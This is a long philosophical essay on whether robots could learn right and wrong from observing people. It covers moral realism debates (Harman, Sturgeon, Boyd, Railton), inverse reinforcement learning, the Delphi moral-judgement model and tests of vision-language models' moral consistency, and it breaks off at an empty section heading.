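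Tsu calls the frame problem a difficulty for AI and not for people. This is hard to reconcile with Tsu's appeal to neural networks to explain how people perceive what matters. If a neural network explains how people do this, an artificial one might do it too. It would not have to check every fact against a list, because training would have led it to give most details little weight. But it might also ignore a detail that matters for the first time.

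### Whether principles explain verdicts

Even if there are true moral principles, they may not explain why a particular blow was wrong. Berker's argument that the pain does all the explaining, and that the principle only describes the connection, is half of a dilemma in *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*. The other half concerns principles that leave out the word "because", such as "necessarily, if an act breaks a promise, it is wrong unless something outweighs this". Such a principle states a necessary connection, which is not enough for an explanation. Berker illustrates this with a ball that is red and round. Necessarily, anything red and round is red, but nobody would explain why the ball is red by citing that truth and the fact that the ball is red and round.

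A defender of principles could say that the principle instead explains why the pain makes the blow wrong. Berker replies that a generalisation does not usually explain its own instances, and that if anything the instances explain the generalisation. The defender could also write the principle so that it includes itself among the things that make the blow wrong. Berker thinks this is circular, because the explanation keeps referring back to itself and never reaches anything independent.

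Berker concludes that moral principles summarise many particular explanations. This is compatible with generalism about which principles are true, because a summary can be short and have no exceptions. *Moral Generalizations and Moral Explanatory Pluralism* objects that moral philosophers widely agree that principles are important in explanations. Berker can accept much of this, since a principle can state what makes acts wrong without being one of the things that make them wrong. Berker's argument works well against counting a principle among the things that make a blow wrong, but it leaves open whether anyone needs principles to find out which blows are wrong. Berker deliberately sets aside principles that guide action.

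A robot could use a summary as a guide even if the summary does not make any act wrong, just as a doctor can use a table of symptoms that does not cause the disease. But the entries in Berker's summary are facts such as "this blow was wrong because it hurt". A robot that has recorded a thousand blows and cries has no such entries unless people supply the verdicts or it can perceive the wrongness for itself.

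## Whether moral facts can be observed

Gilbert Harman thought that people can obviously perceive wrongness in one sense. In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), he asks you to imagine rounding a corner and seeing young hoodlums pour petrol over a cat and set it alight. You don't have to work out that this is wrong, because you can see that it is. But Harman doubted whether the wrongness has anything to do with your seeing it.

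Harman compared a person who sees cruelty to an animal and thinks it wrong with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks "there goes a proton". Both observations depend on earlier beliefs, since nobody ignorant of physics would see a proton in the trail. But the best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a real proton. According to Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022), Harman explains the moral thought by the person's existing belief that cruelty to animals is wrong. According to Pomona College's *Moral and Scientific Observations* (2022), he attributes such observations to upbringing and psychology, which would produce the same thoughts even if there were no moral facts.

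The argument is even easier to make about the robot. An engineer who had the recording, the weight on fear and the update rule could predict exactly what value the robot would store for hitting, without an opinion on whether hitting is wrong.

### Sturgeon's question

Nicholas Sturgeon argued in "Moral Explanations" (1985) that people routinely explain events by moral facts, as when they cite Hitler's depravity to help explain what he did. Sturgeon tests such an explanation by asking what would have happened if the moral fact had been different. In this case, he concludes that Hitler would not have acted as he did if he had not been depraved.

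In the cat case, the test is whether the act would have happened, and whether you would have condemned it, if it had not been wrong. Two acts cannot differ only in wrongness, so something else about this one would have to change. The hoodlums might, for example, be pouring water over an overheated cat. Then nobody would be burning a cat and you would not condemn anyone, so your thought does depend on the wrongness.

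Harman needs to suppose instead that the hoodlums burn the cat exactly as before, but that what they do isn't wrong. You would still condemn them. But Sturgeon points out that one can treat the proton the same way, since the physicist would still have thought "there goes a proton" if something else had made an identical vapour trail. Physicists dismiss this possibility because they have good theoretical reasons to think that protons make such trails. Sturgeon claims the same right to rely on moral beliefs when deciding what an innocent act would have looked like.

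Harman replied in 1986 that Sturgeon's test is too easy to pass. Wrongness might depend on the natural facts and yet cause nothing. A car's shadow, for example, does not move the car, even though the car would have stayed still if the shadow had. Harman wanted an account of how an act's wrongness affects the person who condemns it. In his example, Jane sees Albert hitting a cat, and it is not credible that the wrongness of the blow alters the light that reaches her eyes.

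That demand is fair, and it applies to cameras as well as eyes. However, the victim's pain does not alter the light directly either. It affects the camera through a grimace and the microphone through a cry, and it still helps to explain the recording. If the wrongness of a blow simply consists in something like deliberately causing needless pain, it affects the sensors in the same way. So Sturgeon's reply succeeds only if wrongness is a natural fact of this kind.

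Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) suggest resisting Harman by another route, comparing wrongness with colour. Facts about human eyes help to explain why people call tomatoes red, but few people conclude that tomatoes aren't red. Perhaps being red just is being disposed to look red to normal viewers, and being wrong just is being disposed to attract condemnation from normal observers. A robot could then observe wrongness by observing reactions. But someone has to decide which observers are normal. The robot with the reversed weight on fear has good sensors, and anyone who excludes it for enjoying other people's fear has already taken a moral position.

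### Wrongness as a natural property

Richard Boyd, in "How to Be a Moral Realist" (1988), compares goodness with health. Health is a cluster of conditions, such as sound organs and resistance to infection, that tend to sustain one another. Boyd thinks that human goods form a similar cluster, which includes friendship, cooperation, the meeting of physical needs and some control over one's own life. On his view, an act is good to the extent that it sustains this cluster. A robot that lived with a family for years could observe much of this. If one person hit another, it might record that the blow hurt for an hour and that the two stopped cooking together for a month.

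Boyd also explains how the word "good" could refer to this cluster before anyone had described it. People talked about water long before they knew its chemistry, and their word referred to H₂O because H₂O regulated how they used the word. If they mistook some other liquid for water, they tended to find out. Boyd holds that "good" likewise refers to whatever property tends, over time, to make people's use of the word approximately match it.

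Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986) starts from what is good for one person. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, craves milk, but he is dehydrated, so milk will make him worse and clear fluids will help. Railton says that Lonnie's good is what a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want. If Lonnie happens to drink clear fluids and feels better, he may start to want them without knowing why. What is good for him therefore helps to explain how his desires change.

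Railton holds that an act is morally right if it would be rational when everyone's interests counted equally. Societies that neglect some people's interests tend to produce discontent, which can push them to change. On a smaller scale, a person who is regularly hit by someone they live with may hide, withdraw or leave, and a robot could record these responses as the effects of a wrong.

But the attacker may also be discontented when someone stops the blows. The robot could measure both people's discontent and still need a reason to count it equally. Railton builds equal counting into his definition of rightness, which he offers as an improvement on ordinary usage, not as something learned from the measurements. Victims too weak to protest may also leave little discontent to record.

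Frank Jackson, partly in work with Philip Pettit, has a more general way of identifying moral properties with natural ones. It begins by writing out everything that people believe about morality once they have argued their way past the inconsistencies. This includes claims about which acts are wrong ("hurting people for fun is wrong"), how moral ideas are connected ("if someone has a right to something, it is wrong to take it") and how they affect conduct ("people tend to avoid what they think is wrong"). The result is one very long sentence:

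M(right, wrong, fair, …)

Jackson then replaces each moral word with a variable:

M(x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

Wrongness is the property that takes the place of x₂ in the only set of properties that makes this sentence true. The method comes from David Lewis, who used it to define theoretical terms in science. It works like a detective announcing that X robbed the bank, Y drove the car, and Y is X's cousin. The detective hasn't named anyone, but the police can now look for the two people who fit the description.

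Jackson's theory, moral functionalism, identifies moral properties by the roles they fill in a long sentence made up of people's moral beliefs. If the theory is correct, wrongness is a natural property, but a robot would need the sentence to know which one. The theory also assumes that argument would eventually bring people to a single set of moral beliefs. If it would not, different groups would have different sentences, and a different property might fill the role of wrongness in each.

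### Howard and Muntean's agent

In *Artificial Moral Cognition*, Howard and Muntean use a version of functionalism to design an artificial agent. They reject rules and want the agent to learn patterns from data about how people behave. They call their version "dispositional" because the agent learns stable tendencies, which they compare to virtues.

*Artificial Moral Cognition* uses the example of an overcrowded lifeboat. The agent receives a list of numbers describing the situation, some of which can flag bad intentions, such as taking a bribe, favouring a particular passenger or wanting the passengers' belongings. The agent doesn't have to detect a bribe, because the input already flags it. According to the paper's notes, the intentions of the people being studied are "merely input data" and correspond to nothing inside the agent.

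*A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* (Muntean and Howard, 2016) describes an agent that must classify actions as right, wrong or neutral, including actions in situations it has not encountered before. In supervised learning, a neural network adjusts itself to match examples that come with answers. An evolutionary algorithm also scores a population of networks and varies their settings, wiring and learning methods, so that better networks gradually replace worse ones. Muntean and Howard hope this will produce the smallest set of virtues that can handle a large number of problems.

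They tested much less than this. Stenseke found that they had only fragmentary results, from an experiment in which networks learned to spot anomalies in moral data. Stenseke also thinks that there are too many possible networks to search in practice, and that the standard for scoring them is so unclear that a morally excellent agent might never appear, even with unlimited computing power.

An anomaly detector would be poorly suited to the lifeboat case in any case, because giving up a seat to a stranger and throwing a stranger overboard are both unusual. To tell them apart, the network needs labels on its examples or a score that decides which networks survive. The labels or score determine which property counts as wrongness, a role that people's moral beliefs play in Jackson's theory.

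### Seeing that an act is wrong

Robert Audi argues in *Moral Perception* (2013) that people can literally see that an act is wrong. You can see that a friend is angry by seeing the flushed face and clenched jaw, although anger has no shape or colour of its own. Similarly, Audi thinks you see the wrongness of an act by seeing the features that make it wrong and responding to them appropriately. The response might be indignation, or a sense that the act does not fit the situation. He doesn't think you have to infer the wrongness from a principle.

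Many critics suspect that people who seem to perceive moral facts are relying on moral beliefs they already hold. Two people at a cockfight may have an equally good view, yet one sees cruelty and the other sees sport. Audi can answer that perception often takes training. A birdwatcher sees a warbler where others see a small brown bird, and the training doesn't turn the sighting into an inference.

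In 2015 the philosopher David Faraci made the more precise objection that perceiving one thing by perceiving another gives you knowledge only if you have some grasp of how the two are connected. A fuel gauge lets a driver see that the tank is empty only if the driver knows what the gauge measures. People can learn that flushed faces go with anger, because angry friends also shout, slam doors and admit to being angry. Nobody has learned in the same way that the wrongness of a blow goes with the pain and the malice, because nobody has observed the wrongness separately from them. Faraci concludes that any moral knowledge we get by perception rests on moral knowledge that we get in some other way.

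This seems right, and it limits how useful Audi's account could be for a robot. Training might enable the robot to condemn a blow as quickly and effortlessly as a person does, but the robot would still need that other moral knowledge.

### Moral Twin Earth

Boyd's theory also depends on the idea that causal contact can give moral words their meaning. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons began attacking this idea in the early 1990s with a thought experiment adapted from Hilary Putnam. In Putnam's version, Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a chemical other than H₂O. Its inhabitants use "water" to refer to that chemical, so they do not contradict anyone on Earth when they deny that "water" is H₂O.

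The Moral Twin Earth thought experiment imagines two planets that differ in how people use the word "right". It assumes that on Earth, people's use of the word responds over time to which acts have the best consequences. On Twin Earth, people feel guilt more readily and sympathy less, and their use of the word responds to whether acts respect certain duties. On both planets the word guides decisions, praise and blame. If an Earthling says it is right to kill one person to save five, and a Twin Earthling says it is not, most readers think the two disagree. But if causal contact fixes meaning, they are talking about different properties, so both are correct and there is no disagreement between them.

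The two robots raise the same problem. Suppose each learns to call the acts it values highly "right". The original robot uses the word for acts that calm people down, and the reversed robot uses it for acts that frighten them. On a simple causal theory, "hitting is right" is true when the reversed robot says it, because its word "right" refers to something like frightening people. Observation has given both robots' words a meaning, but the robots still conflict over whether to block the next punch.

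The naturalist David Brink replies that causal contact is only part of what fixes reference. People also intend their moral words to pick out what would justify their conduct to one another. If people on both planets have this intention, they may be talking about the same thing, in which case they do disagree. To disagree with them, a robot would need the same intention, which it would not necessarily acquire by watching people. David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell reply instead that people can disagree even when they mean different things by their words, because they may be disputing what to do or how to use a word. This lets naturalists keep the causal theory, but they must accept that the reversed robot's statement is true. People would then have to oppose that robot on some ground other than that it said something false.

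### What ordinary learning can track

In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2016) returns to these questions with evidence from psychology and neuroscience. To avoid assuming that any one moral theory is correct, Railton lists features that moral thinking has on almost every theory. It is impartial, general, consistent and independent of authority. It also guides thought and action, and treats harm and benefit to others as important in themselves. Railton argues that people can acquire attitudes with these features through the same processes by which they learn about causes and places.

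Railton compares the way infants learn about people to the way rats learn a maze. A rat builds a map that is not centred on itself, and its brain rehearses shortcuts it has never taken. Railton thinks infants benefit in a similar way from mapping the people around them from no particular point of view. For example, a child whom an adult currently favours still needs to notice the favouritism, because the adult's favourites can change.

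Some of Railton's evidence comes from the puppet experiments with infants, which larger studies have since failed to replicate. The evidence about older children does not depend on those experiments. By about three or four, children in many cultures treat harming someone as more serious than breaking a social rule, and they resist hurting someone even if an adult in charge makes a new rule requiring it. From about six, some children in meat-eating families refuse to eat meat, and they are more likely than children from vegetarian families to give animal suffering as their reason.

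These young vegetarians are a problem for anyone who explains moral observations by upbringing alone, since everything in their upbringing favoured eating meat. They are less of a problem for Harman, who also mentioned psychology. A child who learns where meat comes from and has some sympathy for animals might stop eating it, and this explanation doesn't depend on eating meat being wrong.

Railton also doubts that a stored aversion to pushing people explains the usual verdict on the footbridge case. In one class, 42 students considered a suicide bomber about to board a crowded bus. They could save five passengers by shoving a large man onto the bomber, which would kill both men. This requires as much physical force as the footbridge case, but 70% said they should shove him. Railton concludes that moral intuitions draw on a rich model of the whole situation. The two cases differ in many other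 ways, as Railton admits, and an informal poll can't establish which difference mattered.

A learner of this kind will learn poorly from an unrepresentative sample. Railton notes that children in the same society tend to pick up similar unconscious biases by about age six, and that children from stigmatised groups often absorb the bias against their own group. Wider experience can correct such biases. Railton's example is the rapid change in attitudes towards gay people once others realised they had been working and living alongside them. A robot that had wrongly learned to expect violence from people with a certain accent could improve in the same way.

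Railton, too, holds that learning needs more than sensation. He follows Hume in thinking that sympathy supplies what is missing, and cites evidence that people who imagine another person's pain mainly register how unpleasant it is. A learner who does this knows that a blow is bad for the victim, but a spiteful learner can know this too and be pleased by it.

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) applies the idea to machines. Language models learn grammar without anyone programming it in, and Railton asks whether similar methods could find the ethically relevant structure in human interactions. A machine would not have to feel what others feel if it could model their inner states from their behaviour and "accord intrinsic weight" to their goals. This raises the question of where that weight would come from.

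Railton argues in part that concern for others may be hard to separate from intelligence. People with psychopathy have trouble controlling impulses and foreseeing harm to themselves as well as to others. Schemers can exploit a community that shares knowledge, but they are bad at building one. Self-driving cars that pooled their data would learn to drive safely much faster than cars that competed. These are good reasons for an intelligent machine to cooperate with anyone who has something to offer, but they do not cover the cat in Harman's example, which has no data to share.

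### What a robot that only observes could offer

*Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* (Frank and Klincewicz, 2016) compares what different philosophers could hope for from a moral machine. Realists think there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, so they can hope for a "moral microscope" that detects what people miss. If Sturgeon is right that moral facts have effects, a robot might pick up effects too faint or slow for people to notice, such as what years of small humiliations do to a family. It might also avoid the common human failing of feeling less for each victim as the number of victims rises.

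It would be hard to know whether the moral microscope works, because Frank and Klincewicz think that people could check its results only against their other moral judgements. When Galileo's telescope was new, a sceptic could point it at a distant building and then walk over to look. People could likewise test a moral microscope on easy cases, such as the burning cat. But if it then indicated that some widely accepted practice was wrong, they would have no independent way to check, and would have to decide whether to trust the robot or their own considered judgement.

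Some realists would not expect moral facts to be observable. If Scanlon is right that we discover pure claims about reasons by careful thought, a robot that only observes would need someone else to supply those claims.

Anti-realists deny that there are independent moral facts, so they think there would be nothing for a moral microscope to detect. They can still expect a simulation of human moral judgement, which Frank and Klincewicz compare to a weather forecasting model. The simulation would predict how people will react to a blow, including their inconsistencies. A realist could build the same simulation, since it requires only that human judgements follow some pattern. Error theorists, who think that all claims about right and wrong are false, could accept that the simulation was accurate and still hold that every judgement it reproduced was mistaken.

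Philosophers on both sides also disagree about whether a moral judgement has to motivate the one who makes it. If it does not, a robot could judge the blow wrong without caring, as some psychopaths seem to do. Frank and Klincewicz point out that this kind of robot would be easier to build, but that is not evidence that the theory is true. If moral judgement does require motivation, a robot that watched the blow and predicted everyone's reaction, but had no inclination to stop it, would not have judged it wrong.

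## What can be learned from human choices and verdicts

A machine could learn about morality from two kinds of data about people. One is a factual record of what people do, such as which needle a nurse picks up or whether a bystander steps into a fight. The other is a set of people's moral opinions, recorded as labels marking acts as right or wrong.

### Inferring values from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the rewards and the machine works out how to behave. In inverse reinforcement learning, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, the machine observes someone's behaviour and infers their reward function, which specifies how much they value each action in each situation. Unlike a robot that only copies someone's movements, a robot that infers what they are trying to achieve can help in situations where it has never watched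 them, and might do the job better than they do.

To make the inference, the machine needs some assumption about how values lead to choices. The earliest methods assumed that people choose what is best by their own lights. Since people make mistakes, later methods usually assume that they are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. For two options, A and B, the usual formula is

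P(A) = e^(β × V(A)) / (e^(β × V(A)) + e^(β × V(B)))

P(A) is the probability of choosing A, V is the value of an option to the person, and β is how rational the person is. Someone with a high β nearly always picks the option they value more. Someone with a β of 0 picks at random, and someone with a negative β tends to pick the option they value less. The formula can be rearranged to give the difference in value:

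V(A) − V(B) = ln(P(A) / P(B)) / β

Suppose a nurse can use a thin needle (A), which hurts less, or a thick one (B), which is quicker. The nurse picks the thin needle nine times in ten, so P(A) / P(B) is 9, and the value of A minus the value of B is ln 9 / β, or about 2.2 / β. If β is 1, the nurse values the thin needle more, by about 2.2. If β is −1, the nurse values the thick needle more by the same amount, but usually fails to pick it. Both descriptions predict that the nurse will pick the thin needle nine times in ten.

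Watching more shifts would not help, because the formula multiplies β by the values, so reversing the signs of both leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Nobody would believe that the nurse has a negative β, but the reason for rejecting that description comes from outside the record of choices.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result about "planners". A planner is whatever turns a person's values into behaviour, including all of the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. The paper assumes that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data on behaviour would not solve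 the problem.

Preferring simpler explanations, as scientists do when several theories fit the same observations, does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and some of the simplest explanations by this measure are useless. One is that the person values nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the person values doing exactly what they do and always succeeds. A third is that the person values doing anything else and always fails. Each needs a program only slightly longer than one that describes the behaviour itself. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart with the values and the planner both reversed, which adds little more to the program than two minus signs.

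They also conjecture that a sensible explanation of human behaviour would be much longer than the useless ones, because it would have to specify every bias and its strength, such as why thinking of an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This seems plausible, but the result about reversed values does not depend on it. That result does require a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct explanation was the shortest, but they would already have to know the correct explanation to do that on purpose.

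### What a normative assumption adds

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as an instance of Hume's problem. They conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions" about which values people are likely to have or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that it cannot learn these from observation alone. In the nurse's case, assuming that β is positive is enough to establish that the nurse prefers the thin needle. Determining the size of the preference requires a further assumption, because a β of 2 would halve it to 1.1.

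People constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree on them. If the nurse picks up the thick needle, winces and swaps it for the thin one, a colleague will conclude that the first choice was a slip. But the wince is also behaviour, and the colleague has to assume that it shows regret.

Looking inside a person might help to show what they want, but we would need to know what the parts of their brain represent. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice stays in. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, but both lead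 her to stay in. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it calculated from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. We would still need to know that a variable labelled "Bob's behaviour" really stood for that, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair", because a few assumptions together with enough data may be sufficient. Later work partly supports this. In 2021, Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch proved that a machine can recover a noisily rational person's reward function, up to a constant, by observing the person in sufficiently different environments. However, their proof takes the model of noisy choice as given, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that even a slightly wrong model of how people choose can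 lead to large errors about what they value.

These assumptions are normative mainly in that they concern rationality. They help the robot infer what the nurse values, but not whether the nurse is right to value it. Suppose the robot applies the same method to someone who hits another member of the household whenever nobody else is around. It will infer, probably correctly, that the attacker values hitting. If it then helps people get what they value, it will help the attacker. To avoid this, somebody has to add the moral premise that the nurse's aim deserves help and the attacker's does not.

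### The Specification Trap

In *The Specification Trap*, which first appeared in December 2025, Spizzirri (2026) uses Hume's problem to argue against most current methods of giving AI systems human values. The argument applies to any method that fixes a formal statement of values and then trains the machine to satisfy it. Such methods include inverse reinforcement learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a program learns from their choices how to score answers. That program typically uses the noisy-choice formula with a positive β.

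Spizzirri combines three difficulties. The first, from Hume, is that a record of someone's preference for one answer over another looks the same whether they acted on a deep conviction, a whim, a misunderstanding or a wish to influence the machine. The second comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no weighting of them is the correct one. The third is that a capable machine changes the world its values were written for. Suppose engineers train an assistant to get people's consent, defined as their explicit approval. If people come to trust it like a friend, they may approve things they would otherwise have refused, and their approval will no longer be the kind of consent the engineers cared about.

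Researchers have partial remedies for each difficulty, but Spizzirri argues that the remedies undermine one another. Engineers can respond to Berlin by giving the machine several separate goals instead of a single score. When the goals conflict, though, the machine must still act, and engineers cannot determine from records of human behaviour which goal should take priority. Spizzirri argues that the difficulties become inescapable when people stop revising the statement of values, and that the solution is an "open" system that keeps revising its values, and the concepts it uses to understand them, through its dealings with people.

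The best reply, which Spizzirri considers, is that engineers can assume a moral framework and use data to fill in the details, rather than derive values from behaviour. For example, they could assume that everyone's pain counts equally and then measure which needle hurts more. Spizzirri answers that this only moves the gap, because the framework is itself a normative commitment. That is true, but it is a weak objection, since Hume's Law allows arguments that have a normative premise. The remaining question is whether the premise is a good one. Spizzirri argues against one common premise, that a person's values fit on a single scale, but this argument relies on Berlin rather than Hume. If Berlin is right, engineers need to replace that premise with a better one.

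Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, make a distinction that strengthens this reply, between deciding which norms a machine should follow and getting the machine to follow them. They regard human feedback, crowdsourced judgements and written lists of principles as solutions to the second problem only. If they are right, human feedback is not flawed because it cannot establish which norms are correct, since that would have to be decided separately anyway.

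Hume's gap also affects Spizzirri's open system, because a machine that talks with people for years only collects more facts about what they say and do. Spizzirri accepts that nothing closes the gap and concedes that critics could call open specification a placeholder for a solution. The third difficulty is still a good reason to keep revising a machine's values, but engineers can keep using premises and revise them from time to time.

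### Training on verdicts

The best-known attempt to learn from labels is Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute for AI that takes a short description of an act and returns a verdict such as "it's rude". In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report how they trained and tested it. They started with a language model already trained to answer common-sense questions, because moral judgement depends on such knowledge. Judging someone who tells a child to touch a socket with a coin, for example, requires knowing that electricity is dangerous. They then trained the model on 1.7 million moral judgements, mostly from educated, white American crowdworkers. The judgements came from existing collections, and the researchers used them "as is", according to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), an earlier paper on Delphi.

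Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of examples it had not seen. GPT-4, given no examples to learn from, matched 79.5%. The older GPT-3 matched 60.2% without examples and 82.8% after seeing some. Jiang and colleagues infer that general training is not enough to predict people's moral judgements and that machines need explicit moral teaching. The comparison is a little unfair, because Delphi had learned from the same pool of labellers, and all the models it beat are now old.

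A better test of Delphi is to add details to a situation one at a time. Delphi called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. The researchers wrote 259 situations of this kind. Whenever a detail changed people's judgement, Delphi's judgement moved in the same direction. When the researchers also required the size of the change to match, agreement fell to 74.5%.

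An example from Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* shows why amounts matter in moral judgement. Delphi called it reasonable to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's children, okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million, and wasteful to spend $15 billion. Delphi became less approving as the sum rose, but most parents would have objected to a sum several orders of magnitude smaller.

Some of Delphi's other errors were more serious. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of the 8,094 statements, or about 105. It rejected 6.1% of those that described people by their social and economic position, such as "homeless people". Delphi also called eating with the left hand normal in India, where many people consider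 it offensive.

When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the error rate fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. They suggest that the first wording describes the world as it is and the second describes an ideal. That is a reasonable guess, because in many places poor people cannot exercise rights they ought to have. If they are right, Delphi had learned something about the difference between "is" and "ought". It could have learned this from the labels or from its language model's training text, since both contain many statements about what ought to happen.

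### Whether an average verdict is a moral one

Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a model of how people judge, without endorsing the judgements. Their inspiration was a procedure that John Rawls proposed in 1951, in which a philosopher collects many people's judgements about particular cases and looks for the patterns behind them. Jiang and colleagues accept that this is only half of reflective equilibrium, which also lets principles correct judgements. (They also tried adding hand-written principles, which makes a hybrid system.)

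In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) respond to the 2021 version of Delphi, a program that gives moral verdicts. They argue that any program of this kind is "unsafe at any accuracy". In their view, a program that answers "it's wrong" is telling people what they ought not to do, whatever its makers intended.

Talat and colleagues are right that Delphi makes a normative claim when it prints "it's wrong", though the underlying prediction of what crowdworkers would say is still only descriptive ethics. The claim relies on the unstated premise that an act is wrong if most of these crowdworkers call it wrong.

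Talat and colleagues attack that premise too. They recall a contest in which many people guessed the weight of an ox and the average came very close. The average was informative because the ox had a weight that someone could check. They argue that morality has no such check, and that the average opinion has often been terrible. Their examples include past acceptance of slavery and present hostility to Roma people in parts of Europe. They think that ethics develops through argument and dissent, and that a program which outputs the majority view leaves no room for either.

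A defender of averaging could appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, which Steingrüber and Baum discuss. If voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of judging an act correctly, the majority will be correct about 98% of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be correct only about 2% of the time. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer. So before relying on the crowd, one needs some reason, apart from the votes themselves, to think that its members are better than chance at moral judgement.

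The labels also mix different kinds of judgement. Delphi output "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, and "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee while pregnant and for drinking coffee as a Mormon. Talat and colleagues point out that these are matters of health and religious rule. Jiang and colleagues mixed moral and social norms deliberately, because they doubt that a clear line separates the two. That may justify including table manners, but it doesn't explain the judgement about soy milk, since drinking it harms only the drinker. A program trained on such labels learns when people call something "bad", which includes many things that are not wrong.

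### Verdicts on pictures

Delphi takes sentences as input, so someone has already chosen which parts of the scene to mention. A robot would have to start from the image. In *Visual moral inference and communication*, Zhu, Ramezani and Xu (2025) trained models to predict how people morally judge photographs. Models that combined vision with language predicted these judgements more precisely than text-only models. Images therefore contain some morally useful information that text models miss, although the models learned how to use it from people's ratings.

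Real photographs differ in hundreds of ways, so ratings of them do not show which feature a model responded to. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead generated scenes in the style of a video game. They could change how many people an action would save, whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether the person acting stood to gain, or who the victims were, while keeping everything else the same. They made 84,240 scenes and tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the six is among the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

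The researchers gave each model the same dilemmas in three forms. In the first, the model decided from a short text. In the second, it wrote a description of a picture that had the dilemma printed on it, then decided from that description. In the third, it decided directly from the picture. The researchers checked that the models could read the printed words, so misreading is unlikely to explain a difference between the second and third forms.

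The number of lives at stake often mattered less when the models decided from pictures rather than text. Given text, Llama 3.2 chose to act about 10% of the time when acting would kill ten people for every one it saved, and about 60% of the time when it would save ten for every one it killed. Given pictures, it acted 30% to 35% of the time regardless of this ratio. LLaVA, an older model, acted about 10% of the time given text and nearly always given pictures, even when acting killed far more people than it saved.

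The pattern was similar for intentions. Llama's odds of acting fell by about a third when a text made the harm a means to saving others rather than a side effect. They fell by about a fifth when Llama decided from its own notes, and rose slightly when it decided from the picture. Personal gain lowered LLaVA's odds of acting by about 16% in text but raised them by about 58% in pictures. Gemini changed less than most models between text and pictures, and the larger of two Qwen models was more consistent than the smaller one.

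Yang and colleagues compare this to human psychology, with pictures triggering fast intuition and text allowing slow deliberation, but the comparison is speculative. They also suggest a simpler cause, that companies have done most of their safety training on text. Some models did much better, which fits this explanation at least as well as the first.

A model that gives opposite answers to the same dilemma in text and in a picture must be wrong at least once if the dilemma has a correct answer. Testers can detect this inconsistency without deciding which answer is correct. The experiment's other results are harder to judge. The models preferred to save the young over the old, civilians over criminals, women over men and the poor over the rich when given text, but nearly all of these preferences shrank towards zero when the models were given pictures. Yang and colleagues treat this as a loss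 of values, though someone who thinks that every human life counts equally could call much of it an improvement.

The same problem arises when testers change something that is supposed to be morally irrelevant. In *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues altered text and images in ways meant to leave the moral situation unchanged, and found that models frequently changed their verdicts. Changing a verdict because of a different font, for example, is a real weakness. But testers have to decide which alterations are morally irrelevant, and people who disagree about whether muscular force matters morally would also disagree about whether replacing a push with a switch is irrelevant.

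### What the models had already learned

Suppose a later model passes all these tests. It labels the blow wrong when shown a video of one person hitting another, and it changes its verdict if the punch turns out to be part of a play but not if the wallpaper is different. This would be impressive evidence that a machine can get from pixels to verdicts that people accept, but it would not show that plain facts were enough. The model's training would have included an enormous amount of text in which people call acts cruel, fair or disgraceful, and probably human ratings of its answers as well, so it would have learned from people how to use the word "wrong".

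A fairer test would use a model trained only on recordings, without evaluative words, human ratings or rewards chosen for moral reasons. The researchers would still have to specify which of the patterns it found was wrongness, as they would for any learner that has only factual descriptions.

Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with only a thousandth of its training examples, which suggests that a machine with enough general knowledge needs relatively few moral labels from people. Delphi's general knowledge came from text that already contained moral opinions, so the result does not carry over directly to a model trained on recordings. Still, it is encouraging for roboticists who think a machine can learn most of what it needs from experience. A single trusted label on one blow would be enough to show which robot had judged it wrongly, the original or the one with the reversed weight on fear.

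## Robots that are given principles

Engineers can write a robot's values into its program instead of extracting them from recordings or labels. One part of the program uses the sensors only for facts, and a separate part specifies which facts matter and how much. In the room where one person hits another, the first part might predict that the fist will land and hurt, and the second might contain a principle like Cohen's "pain ought not to be caused".

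### A robot that looks ahead

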